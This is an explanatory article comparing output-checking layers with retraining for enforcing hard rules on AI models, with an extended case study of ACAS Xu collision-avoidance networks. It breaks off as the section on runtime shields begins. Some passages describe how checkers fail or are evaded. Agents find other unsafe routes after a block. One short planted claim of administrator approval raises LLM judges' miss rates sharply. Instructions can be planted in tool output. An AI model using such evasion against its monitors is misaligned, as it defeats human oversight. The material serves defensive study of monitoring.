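# Checking the outputs of a deployed AI model against hard rules, compared with retraining the model

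## What it means to check a model's outputs instead of retraining it

A deployed AI model may have to follow a rule that it never learned in training, or that it follows only most of the time. Its developers can change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, by training the model further or editing the weights. Or they can leave the weights alone and add a second component that checks each output and stops or alters any that break the rule. Engineers have used both methods in aircraft collision avoidance, robotics, customer service and chatbots. The methods differ in what they guarantee, the resources they require and how easily they can be updated when the rule changes.

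The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) governs companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a notice at least every three hours of continuing interaction, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Suppose a company had finished training its chatbot before the governor approved the bill that October. It could write conversations in which the reminder appears at the right moments and train the model on them. The model would then usually give the reminder, provided that someone also supplied it with the time and the user's age. The company could instead write a few lines of code that read the account record, track the time and insert the notice. If the legislature later changed the interval from three hours to two, an engineer would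 only need to change one number in that code.

The three-hour notice is a hard constraint, meaning a rule that must hold every time rather than on average. The base model is the trained model, whose weights stay fixed, and the checking layer is the component outside it. The specification is the rule written precisely enough for a checking layer or a training procedure to use. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) divide a chatbot in the same way in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*. Their base model proposes a response, and an "observer" compares it with rules kept outside the model, so a designer can add or withdraw a rule without retraining. They also stress the difference between detecting a violation and preventing one. A classifier that scores a response after the user has read it can detect a violation but can't prevent it.

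A checking layer that finds a violation can block the output or correct it. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026), for example, corrects a network's numerical output step by step until it satisfies a set of equations and inequalities to within a chosen tolerance. Other layers substitute a fallback prepared in advance, such as a fixed message or a cautious manoeuvre, or return the output to the model for another attempt. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest limiting the number of attempts, since a model may never produce an acceptable output. The layer can also pass the case to a person. Some layers act before an output is complete. A shield allows a controller to take only actions after which it can still keep the rule. As a language model writes, constrained decoding rules out any next piece of text that would break a required format.

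Blocking a bad output does not ensure that the model then produces a good one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports one experiment with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The checking layer blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes after a block.

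### Exact and learned checkers

What a checking layer can guarantee depends first on how it decides whether an output breaks a rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an assistant that sends email and moves money under three rules. The assistant must never transfer more than a fixed sum to one recipient in a day, send anything after the user has revoked its access, or email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. A program can check the transfer rule by keeping a running total and the revocation rule by storing one flag, but no method that simple can determine whether a paragraph contains personal information.

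An exact checker computes whether an output meets the formal rule. A learned checker is a trained model that estimates this, so it can make two kinds of error: a miss, where the layer lets through an output that breaks the rule, and a false block, where it stops or alters an output that obeys the rule.

Most learned checkers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the layer intervenes. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false blocks. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that for any given information about an output, each miss rate has a lowest attainable false-block rate. No combination of checkers using the same information can go below it. Ray had 23 models score 132 short texts, of which 97 were ordinary requests and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant. With the threshold set to keep misses under 10%,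 the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the attacks and blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. With so few attacks to calibrate on, a 5% limit resulted in all 23 models blocking everything.

"Hard" therefore means two different things. An exact checker blocks every output that breaks the formal rule, whatever the base model produces. A learned checker's rule may be equally strict, but the operator has only a miss rate measured on a sample of inputs, which applies only to similar inputs. Even a small miss rate can make a failure likely over many attempts. If a checker misses 1% of violations and an agent attempts 100, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent.

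Tightening the threshold does not make an estimated score exact. Ramnauth and colleagues give each rule a "rigidity", which sets how far a reply may fall short. If the minimum empathy score is 0.50, a reply that scores 0.47 passes with a tolerance of 0.05 and fails with a tolerance of 0.01, but the 0.47 is an estimate in both cases. The California statute contains both a rule that can be checked exactly and one that relies on an estimate. It makes the three-hour notice a flat duty, which a clock can check. Sexually explicit images have to be recognised by a less certain method, and for these the statute requires only "reasonable measures".

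### Three conditions of a guarantee

Even an exact checker provides a guarantee only if the specification expresses what people want, the checker receives everything the rule depends on, and no output can bypass the checker. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), a computer security paper, includes all three conditions, and they apply to AI models almost unchanged.

Schneider's example of a specification is a rule that a program may send no messages after it has read a file. A monitor enforces this rule only if its formal term "Send" covers every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones deep in the system. The problem is worse when the rule starts out in ordinary language. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models translated instructions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the meaning. This is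 one benchmark, and their survey gives most of the field's main findings its lowest grade of certainty, but the difficulty is not limited to translation by language models. *Tether* (2026), which describes a rule engine for AI agents, uses a policy of 24 rules with numerous exemptions in its experiments. It has a language model try to write a machine-checked proof that such a policy has the properties its author intended, or else find a counterexample. This catches mistakes in the rules, but someone still has to state the intended properties correctly.

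A model can be proven to meet its specification and still give wrong answers if the specification is wrong or outdated. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studies small neural networks whose weights a language model writes directly from a description. The paper proves that one of these networks computes tax under the 2024 rate schedule to within $1.90, for incomes up to $2 million. The proof would still hold in a year with different rates, but the network's answers would be wrong for that year. The paper's calendar network gives the correct weekday for every real date from 1600 to 2399, but it also returns a weekday for impossible dates, without any warning.

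The condition about information is easy to overlook, because an action can look the same whether or not anyone authorised it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases in which the action and the instruction were identical. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from text that a tool had returned, which an outsider could have planted. A checker that receives only the action can do no better than chance. When Ray also supplied the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion weights rated the unauthorised case as more suspect in 97% of pairs, one with 3 billion in 56%, and one with half a billion in 50%. The information is therefore necessary, but a weak checker may still fail to use it.

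To prevent a program from bypassing its monitor, Schneider requires that every relevant step pass through the monitor and that the program be unable to write to the monitor's memory. A gate on an agent's email tool achieves little if the agent can also run a command that sends mail.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce at all

Suppose all three conditions hold. Some rules remain out of reach of any component that only watches behaviour, and Schneider worked out which. His monitor observes a program's steps and has one power, to halt the program before a forbidden step. Such a monitor sees one run at a time, so each run must obey or break the rule on its own. It has no access to the future, so it must stop an unacceptable partial run even if a later step would have put things right. And it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. The rules that fit these limits are safety properties,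 rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Formally, write P(σ) for "the run σ obeys the rule". P is a safety property if

¬P(σ) ⇒ there is a finite beginning σ′ of σ such that ¬P(τ) for every run τ that begins with σ′.

Once a run breaks a rule of this kind, nothing that happens later can make it comply. "No message after a file read" is such a rule, and a monitor with two states enforces it. The monitor starts in a state that permits everything. At the first file read it switches to the other state, and from then on it halts the program at any attempt to send a message.

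"A customer who pays will receive the service" is not a safety property, because the service could still arrive however long the customer has waited, so the rule is never definitely broken. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything other than deliver after payment, but a seller who does nothing breaks no rule that the monitor can enforce. Rules about information flow are not safety properties either, for a different reason. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have done had the secret been different, which a single run doesn't show. The same problem applies to a rule that an applicant's sex must make no difference to a lending model's decision.

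Schneider's result holds in only one direction, because a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. His example is a rule that no user may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program cannot enforce this rule, because the user's waiting time keeps increasing. The three-hour notice also depends on elapsed time, but halting can enforce it, because once the layer ends the conversation there is no continuing interaction to interrupt. A layer that could only stop the chatbot would therefore comply by cutting every minor off at three hours. This is a poor way to comply, and it reflects a general weakness, which is that halting everything at the outset satisfies almost any safety property.

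Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule (no misses), and transparent, meaning that it preserves runs that already obey the rule (no false blocks). They then allow the monitor to suppress the program's actions and insert actions of its own. Such a monitor, which they call an edit automaton, can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had been accepted, then release them once the series as a whole is valid.

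This enlarges the class of enforceable rules to include what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. A rule is a renewal property if an endless run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings do. Renewal properties include every safety property that a halting monitor can enforce, the rule that "a program that does anything must eventually write an audit record", and database transactions, which count only once they are complete. A monitor still cannot enforce "every resource that the program opens, it eventually closes" when there are several resources, because a program can close each of them in turn and yet always have one open.

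The added power depends on being able to hold an action back. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it. This limit is central for AI agents because many of their actions are irreversible. Ray gives the example of the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived. A gate, which must approve or refuse each action before the agent carries it out, can't enforce this rule reliably. If it approves the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it stops a run that would have complied. Ray proves that such gates can enforce only safety properties.

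Designers can often get what they need by rewriting the rule, for instance to require confirmation before payment. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that builds on Schneider's result, uses rules of this form. They allow an action only after a specified safeguard, or require the agent to meet an obligation before it releases a document.

### Changing the model instead

Retraining means changing a model's weights by training it further. It includes fine-tuning, in which developers continue training on a smaller set of examples chosen for the purpose. Training measures the model's error on each example and adjusts the weights to lower the average error. This does not guarantee a low error on every output, because the examples are only a sample of the inputs the model will receive, and the average can be low even when the error on some examples is very high.

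Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that a limit on average damage can be met even when some prompts suffer more than the acceptable amount. Let Z be the damage that fine-tuning does to the model's safe behaviour on a given prompt, let τ be the largest acceptable damage, and let μ be the limit on the average. If Z equals τ + η on a share α of prompts and zero on the rest, the average is α(τ + η), which stays within μ whenever ατ < μ and η is small enough. With τ = 1 and μ = 0.05, 4% of prompts can each suffer damage of 1.25 and the average is exactly 0.05. Entesari and Fazlyab instead limit the share of prompts whose damage exceeds τ. This controls rare failures better than limiting the average does, but it still only limits how often failures occur, and their main experiments allowed 5% of safety examples to exceed the threshold.

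Goertzen and colleagues note that adding a penalty for violations to the training objective does not guarantee that the model will follow the rules, because nothing enforces the penalty once the model is in use. Retraining also involves chance, which is one reason *PRUNE* (2025), a paper on repairing networks, describes the reliability of retraining as difficult to prove.

Weight repair is more targeted. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of inputs that a text classifier gets wrong and a list that it gets right. The method takes one layer of the network and approximates how a small change in that layer's weights would shift the margin by which the right answer outscores the next-best one. It then solves for a small change that makes the margin positive on the first list and keeps it positive on the second, repeating until the actual network meets both conditions. The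 guarantee covers only the repaired inputs and a small region around each, measured in the network's internal representation. The region's radius is the margin divided by 2L, where L bounds how fast the margin can change. Ordinary fine-tuning of the full layer corrected every failure it trained on, but of all the methods compared, it left the model least robust to unseen attacks.

A network can be guaranteed to follow a rule on every input if the network is small and the rule is exact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that 12 of their 15 networks are exact on every input in their domains, one of which contains 10¹⁶ possible inputs. The largest of the 15 has fewer than 200,000 weights, and they concede that an ordinary program is simpler for a rule that stands on its own. For large models, Ramnauth and colleagues describe the assurance from training as statistical.

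### Misses and false blocks in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a base model produces 1,000,000 outputs, and 2% of them break a rule. Retraining lowers that share to 0.2%. A learned checker misses 1% of the violations it receives and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the outputs that follow the rule.

| Remedy | Violations that get through | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 0 |
| Retraining | 2,000 | 0 |
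| Checker | 200 | 980 |
| Both | 20 | 998 |

The checker alone misses 1% of the 20,000 violations and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the other 980,000 outputs. With both remedies, the checker receives 2,000 violations and 998,000 obedient outputs. The zero for retraining leaves out legitimate requests that the model refuses, and training a model to refuse forbidden requests often leads it to refuse some legitimate ones too.

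The number of false blocks is nearly the same in the last two rows, but the total number of blocks falls. The checker on its own stops 20,780 outputs, and 4.7% of those blocks are mistakes. After retraining, it stops 2,978, and a third of those are mistakes. The same checker's blocks are more likely to be wrong when the base model is better.

The figure of 20 is correct only if the checker misses 1% of the violations that remain after retraining, just as it missed 1% of the original ones. There is little reason to expect this, because retraining tends to remove the ordinary cases and leave the unusual ones, which are also the ones a learned checker gets wrong. If all 200 violations that the checker misses are among the 2,000 that remain after retraining, then retraining and the checker together let through 200, as many as the checker alone.

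Measurements suggest that language models often share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. A model acting as judge therefore passed wrong answers that it would have given itself. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies as judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

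Adding more checkers of the same kind helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten judges built from openly available models, which makes the ten equivalent to about 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine members of a panel were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. These studies compare judges with one another on test questions, not a retrained model with its own checker, so the size of the effect in a given product would have to be measured in that product.

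An attacker can also create the dependence on purpose, since text that misleads the base model may mislead the checker too. Ray added one 16-token claim of an administrator's prior approval to the text that the judges received. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges.

Choosing a checker unlike the base model offers some protection against shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between models from a single company, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller open one. But the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A mixed panel of eleven models was 91.5% accurate by majority vote, slightly below the 93.3% of the three leading models alone.

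## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: correcting the output or training for safety

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, the system advises its own aircraft to keep its course or turn. Its developers first stored this advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that 45 small networks can replace the table in less than 3 MB. Several research groups have since tried to make these networks obey the same written rules, some by correcting the outputs and others by changing the weights.

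Each network receives five measurements: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the designers divided into nine steps. Every network has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,300 weights. It gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second.

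In the original networks, the best advisory has the lowest score. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) reverse this in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, so the highest score wins, as it does in the descriptions below. They also explain that the lower places in the ranking matter because the aircraft's sensors are imprecise. The system considers several possible states of the encounter, weights each advisory's scores by how likely the states are, and picks the advisory with the highest total.

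### Ten rules and the networks that break them

A network only approximates the table, so it may give bad advice on untested inputs. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out an error between the tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties and built a solver that either proves a property for every input in a region or finds an input that violates it.

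| Property | Rule in brief | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Holds on 41, undecided on 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Fails on 35, holds on 1 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: do not advise clear of conflict | 42 | Holds on all |
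| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying away but slower: do not advise clear of conflict | 42 | Holds on all |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: advise strong right | 1 | Holds |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: advise clear of conflict | 1 | Holds |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: advise clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Fails |
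| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: advise strong left | 1 | Holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away: advise clear of conflict | 1 | Holds |

Proving property 1 alone took about 394,500 seconds of computing, or more than four and a half days, for the 41 networks on which the solver finished.

Leino and colleagues count 36 of the 45 networks as unsafe, meaning that each violates at least one property that applies to it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) give the same figure in *ART*. Other counts are slightly lower. The solver found 35 networks that fail property 2, while *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) lists 34.

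Nearly all of the violations concern property 2, and Katz and colleagues report that these later turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. The experiments below show how well each remedy enforces a given rule, but they are weaker evidence of how much safer it makes the aircraft, because the networks did not need to satisfy the rule they violate most often.

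### How the self-correcting layer works

Leino and colleagues leave the network's weights unchanged and add a final layer that uses an exact checker. This layer corrects bad outputs instead of blocking them, because an unmanned aircraft cannot stop the computation in the middle of an encounter.

Each rule has a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the order of the scores. For property 3, the precondition is that the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying in nearly the opposite direction, with both aircraft above certain speeds. If y₀ is the score for clear of conflict and y₁ to y₄ are the scores for the four turns, the postcondition is

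y₀ < y₁ or y₀ < y₂ or y₀ < y₃ or y₀ < y₄.

A postcondition can compare scores with one another, for example by requiring at least one turn to score higher than "clear of conflict", but it cannot compare a score with a fixed number. The layer therefore cannot enforce Property 1, which sets a fixed limit, but it can enforce the other nine properties.

The layer first checks the network's scores against all the rules and passes the scores on unchanged if they comply. Otherwise, it selects the rules whose preconditions hold for the current input and combines their postconditions into a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of comparisons that would satisfy all the selected rules. The layer first tries the alternatives that allow the network's top advisory to stay on top.

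An alternative may contradict itself, for instance by requiring y₀ < y₁, y₁ < y₂ and y₂ < y₀. To detect this, the layer builds a graph with one point for each advisory and, for each comparison, an arrow from the advisory that must score higher to the one that must score lower. The comparisons contradict each other exactly when the arrows form a loop. The layer takes the first alternative without a loop and ranks the five advisories so that every arrow runs from a higher place to a lower one. The network's top advisory keeps first place unless an arrow points to it. Finally, the layer assigns the five original scores, from highest to lowest, to the advisories in their new order.

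Leino and colleagues work through an example with property 2. The intruder is far away and much slower, and the network's scores are [100, 900, 300, 140, 500]. If the advisories are in the order given earlier, clear of conflict has the lowest score, 100, which breaks the rule. The layer can fix this by making clear of conflict outscore any one of the turns. The example uses weak right, so the output must satisfy y₂ < y₀. One ranking that does so is weak left, strong right, clear of conflict, weak right, strong left. The sorted scores are 900, 500, 300, 140 and 100. Clear of conflict is third in the ranking, so it receives 300, and the corrected output is [300, 900, 140, 100, 500], with weak left still scoring highest.

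This correction is larger than necessary. Swapping the scores of "clear of conflict" and "strong left" would give [140, 900, 300, 100, 500], which also satisfies property 2. The layer is designed to preserve the original order where possible, but it guarantees only that the output obeys the rules and that the top advisory stays in place when the rules allow it.

### The guarantee and its conditions

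Write Φ(x, y) for "the scores y obey every rule that applies to the input x", f(x) for the network's scores and f*(x) for the corrected scores. Leino and colleagues prove that

if some y satisfies Φ(x, y), then Φ(x, f*(x)) holds.

This is true for every input and any weights, so developers can obtain the guarantee without analysing the network and can replace the network later without repeating the proof.

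The second result, which they call transparency, is that the layer keeps the network's top advisory in first place if at least one permitted order has it there. Ligatti and colleagues used "transparency" to mean leaving alone the runs that already obey the rule. This guarantee also applies when the original scores break the rule, as in the example.

A theorem about accuracy follows from transparency. If, for every input, at least one permitted order puts the correct advisory first, then the corrected network is right wherever the original network was right. When the original network is right, its top advisory is the correct one. By assumption, some permitted order also puts that advisory first, so the layer keeps it.

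The theorem assumes that the rules never forbid the correct answer. If the correct advisory in some situation were strong right and property 8 allowed only clear of conflict or weak left, the layer would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The theorem also guarantees nothing for inputs where the network is wrong. Property 3 forbids clear of conflict when an intruder approaches head-on, but it does not specify which way to turn. If a network wrongly ranked clear of conflict first, the layer would move one of the turns to the top, but that turn could be in the wrong direction and still satisfy the rule.

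If the rules contradict each other for some input, the layer returns a special symbol instead of an advisory. Leino and colleagues give the example of one rule that requires y₀ < y₁ whenever x ≤ 0.5 and another that requires y₁ < y₀ whenever x ≥ 0.5. No order satisfies both at exactly x = 0.5, so the layer abstains there and works normally everywhere else. The nine ACAS Xu rules never conflict, so the layer always produces an advisory. A designer who adds more rules would have to make sure that they don't introduce a conflict, or provide a fallback manoeuvre. In the worst case, the number of alternatives the layer has to search is the product of the numbers of options in the individual rules. In tests with randomly generated rules, though, adding rules or options hardly slowed the layer down, while adding output classes did.

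### Training with a proof

Unlike ordinary training, Lin and colleagues' method, ART, can end with a proof that the network obeys a rule. ART calculates how badly the network could break the rule anywhere in a region of inputs, then adjusts the weights until the largest possible violation is zero.

A toy network for a car illustrates this. It gives one score to reporting an object detected by radar and another to ignoring it. The car must report any object ahead that is stationary or coming closer, which in the network's units covers every speed from 0 to 5 and every angle from 0.5 to 2.5. ART passes these whole ranges through the network and calculates that the score for reporting lies between −4.25 and 6.25, and the score for ignoring between 0.125 and 7.625. In the worst case, ignoring is ahead by 7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875 points. ART treats this gap, up to a constant factor, as an error to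 reduce along with the ordinary error on labelled examples.

The calculated gap is usually larger than the real one, because the highest score for ignoring and the lowest score for reporting may come from different inputs. ART therefore divides the region into smaller parts, for which the calculated score ranges are narrower. Halving the speed range and the angle range reduces the largest gap from 11.875 to 9.125. In the toy example, after 11 rounds of training and with the region divided into 76 parts, the calculated error was zero in every part, which proves that the network obeys the rule throughout the region.

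When ART succeeds, its guarantee is as strong as the self-correcting layer's. It also covers some rules that the layer cannot express, because it accepts any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs, including the fixed limit in property 1. But training may never reduce the error to zero, and without that there is no proof. Lin and colleagues applied ART to all 45 ACAS Xu networks and succeeded every time, in an average of 69 seconds per network.

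### The layer and ART compared

Leino and colleagues compared the two methods on the same networks, using 5,000 test inputs for each. Their layer enforced nine of the ten properties.

| Method | Unsafe networks made safe | Mean accuracy, 36 unsafe networks | Mean accuracy, 9 safe networks | Added time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 0 of 36 | 100% | 100% | None |
| ART | 36 of 36 | 94.4% | 94.3% | None |
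| Self-correcting layer | 36 of 36 | 100% | 100% | 0.26 ms |

The accuracy figures favour the layer because the test labels came from the original networks. The original training data is not public, so Lin and colleagues sampled inputs at random and treated each original network's answer as correct. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with the original network, which scores 100% by definition. A retrained network would lose accuracy even where it corrected one of the original's mistakes. The layer leaves the network unchanged, so it loses accuracy only when it changes the top advisory.

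For most of the networks, the layer could not have reduced accuracy. Property 2 requires only that "clear of conflict" not be ranked last, and the layer can always ensure this without changing which advisory is ranked first. Of the violations that Katz and colleagues found, only the violation of property 8 requires changing the first-ranked advisory, and none of the test inputs triggered it.

The comparison also seems to understate ART's accuracy. Lin and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 96.1% on the 36 unsafe networks and 96.25% on the 9 safe ones. The comparison's figures of 94.4% and 94.3% match their results for a weaker version of ART, which does not divide the regions and left some networks unsafe. The full method therefore loses closer to 4 percentage points than 6.

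A second experiment, the Collision Detection benchmark, avoids the problem with the labels because its test labels do not come from the network. The network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and each of the 500 rules requires the prediction to stay the same in a small region around a particular input. The original network satisfied 328 rules with 99.9% accuracy. The ART-trained network satisfied 481 with 96.8% accuracy, and the network with the self-correcting layer satisfied all 500 with 99.9%. The layer did not change accuracy because none of the test inputs violated a rule, so it had nothing to correct. ART's loss of about 3 points still shows that training for safety can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, even when the labels are independent of the network.

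The layer's main drawback is delay. Leino and colleagues measured 0.26 ms per decision on a powerful graphics card, which made each ACAS Xu prediction up to eight times slower. An aircraft computer that cannot hold a 2 GB table is unlikely to have such a card, so engineers would need to measure the delay on the real hardware. The delay hardly depends on the size of the network. The layer took 0.82 ms on an image classifier with about 24 million weights and 100 classes.

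At this scale, changing the rules takes little work under either method. An engineer can add a new rule to the layer directly, while ART would need about a minute to retrain each affected network. The missing training data matters more. The layer needs none, but anyone who retrains from the original networks' answers teaches the new networks the same mistakes, except where a rule forbids them. A developer who had the lookup table could train on its answers instead.

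### Repairing the networks after a violation is found

ART trains on whole regions of inputs. A simpler approach is to find individual inputs for which the network's output breaks a rule, add them to the training data and train the network again. Lin and colleagues tried this on eight of the ACAS Xu networks. In most cases the networks still broke the rules afterwards, and their accuracy sometimes fell sharply.

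*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) had better results with a more careful version. It turns each rule into a function that is negative wherever the network breaks the rule. An optimiser then searches for the input with the most negative value. Training continues with a penalty for the violations found, and the penalty doubles if a violation persists. When the search finds no more violations, a separate program tries to prove that the network obeys the rule for every input. If it finds another violation, the process starts again.

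SpecRepair produced a proven repair in 28 of 36 cases. Six cases exceeded the three-hour time limit, and in two the proof was inconclusive. The repaired networks agreed with the originals on a median of 99.5% of test inputs, so where the method worked, it came within half a percentage point of the self-correcting layer. A rival method, nRepair, succeeded in 29 cases, but its median agreement was only 87.6%. It also changed the networks' output scores by a median of almost 2,000 points, compared with 0.1 for SpecRepair. Such large changes matter in ACAS Xu because the system combines scores from several possible states before it chooses an advisory.

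All 28 of SpecRepair's successful repairs were for property 2. None of the four tools in the comparison produced a proven repair for the other three cases, which were one network with property 7, one with property 8 and one with five properties together. ART and the self-correcting layer both cover these properties. Retraining on individual violations therefore failed on the one property whose violation was clearly an error.

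SpecRepair's effect on accuracy varied on other tasks. The accuracy of a network that recognises handwritten digits fell from 97.8% to a median of 96.0% after repair. A weaker image classifier improved from 58.6% to a median of 69.6% in the 88 of 100 cases where the repair succeeded. Further training can make a model better at its task as well as more likely to follow the rules, whereas a checking layer can improve accuracy only on outputs that break a rule.

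Weight repair changes the network more selectively. The networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) repair in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, like those of ACAS Xu, compute a function made of many linear pieces. Each weight affects both the function within a piece and the boundaries between pieces, so the effect of a change is hard to calculate because an input can fall into a different piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore make two copies of the network, one that keeps its weights and determines the boundaries, and another that produces the output. If they change one layer of the second copy, the output for any given input varies linearly with the change, and linear programming, a standard method, can find the smallest change that makes the output meet the rule.

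In their small example, a network gives −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repaired network must give a value between −1 and −0.8 for the first input and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. If Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ are changes to three of the weights, the new outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ and −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

The first requirement means Δ₂ must be at least 0.6. With Δ₂ = 0.6, the second output is −1.9 + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄, so 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ must be at least 1.7. The smallest total change sets Δ₃ to about 1.13 and leaves Δ₄ at zero, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

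The method can also cover infinitely many inputs, because a linear function that obeys the rule at the corners of a region obeys it throughout the region. Finding all the corners becomes difficult as the number of input variables grows. According to Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, the method can handle only two-dimensional regions for networks the size of ACAS Xu, while the ACAS Xu rules cover five-dimensional regions. The method could prove that a repaired network obeys a rule on a two-dimensional slice of such a region, for example with both speeds and the intruder's heading fixed, but not on the whole region.

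Sotoudeh and Thakur report that their repairs carry over to similar faulty inputs with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. Their method guarantees the smallest change to one layer's weights, but even a small change can have a large effect on some outputs. Because the boundaries stay fixed while the functions on either side change, the repaired network's scores can also jump at a boundary. The self-correcting layer can cause similar jumps, because it starts reordering scores as soon as an input meets a rule's precondition. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for the second copy of the network and reports better efficiency, scalability and generalisation than the earlier method in tests that include ACAS Xu. Researchers have also used weight repair on the controller of a prosthetic ankle, where the rules concern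 movement.

### From a single advisory to a whole encounter

All ten properties concern a single output, but an encounter lasts many seconds, and each turn changes the distances and angles that the next network receives. Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice avoids collisions. They suggested combining their solver with earlier work on finding regions where collisions cannot occur, which used a lookup-table version of ACAS X.

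A network that obeys property 3, a rule on one output, may still give its first warning far too late to prevent a collision. The property applies when the intruder is at most 1,800 feet away and approaching head-on, with the aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Their closing speed is at least 1,940 feet per second, so they will meet in less than 0.93 seconds. Even if the aircraft begins a strong turn immediately, it will have moved sideways by only about 22 feet by then.

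The rule also does not limit how advisories follow one another. If a network advised strong left and strong right in alternate seconds, every output could satisfy property 3, but the aircraft would never turn more than 3 degrees from its original course. A correction can also affect later advice, because the previous advisory determines which of the 45 networks the system uses next.

Even a single decision can go wrong when the sensors are uncertain. Suppose the intruder is approaching head-on and is equally likely to be slightly to the left or slightly to the right. In the first state, the scores are [90, 10, 20, 0, 100], so strong right is best. In the second, they are [90, 20, 10, 100, 0], so strong left is best. Both outputs satisfy property 3, because clear of conflict does not have the highest score in either. But the system averages the scores across the two states, which gives [90,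 15, 15, 50, 50], and advises clear of conflict. The self-correcting layer would not intervene, because it checks the scores for each state separately. Checking the averages would require a different rule, because the preconditions refer to one exact state and the sensors cannot establish which state the aircraft is in.

The layer, ART and SpecRepair were evaluated by measuring agreement with the original networks on isolated inputs, which cannot reveal these problems. A more relevant test would run the original, corrected and retrained networks through the same simulated encounters and count collisions and unnecessary turns. To guarantee separation, a rule would have to apply while the aircraft still had room to turn. This requires a model of how both aircraft move and a check over future steps, as in a runtime shield.

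## Controllers that cannot be retrained: runtime shields

The ACAS Xu researchers had the networks' weights, so they could choose between correcting and retraining. An operator who buys a neural controller from another company may not have that choice. Shi, He and colleagues (2024) write in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* that a shield is often the only practical remedy when retraining costs too much or the vendor keeps the network's parameters closed. A shield can work without the parameters because it needs only the machine's state, the command the controller proposes, and a model of how the machine responds, which it uses to calculate where each command could lead.

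### Calculating the safe states

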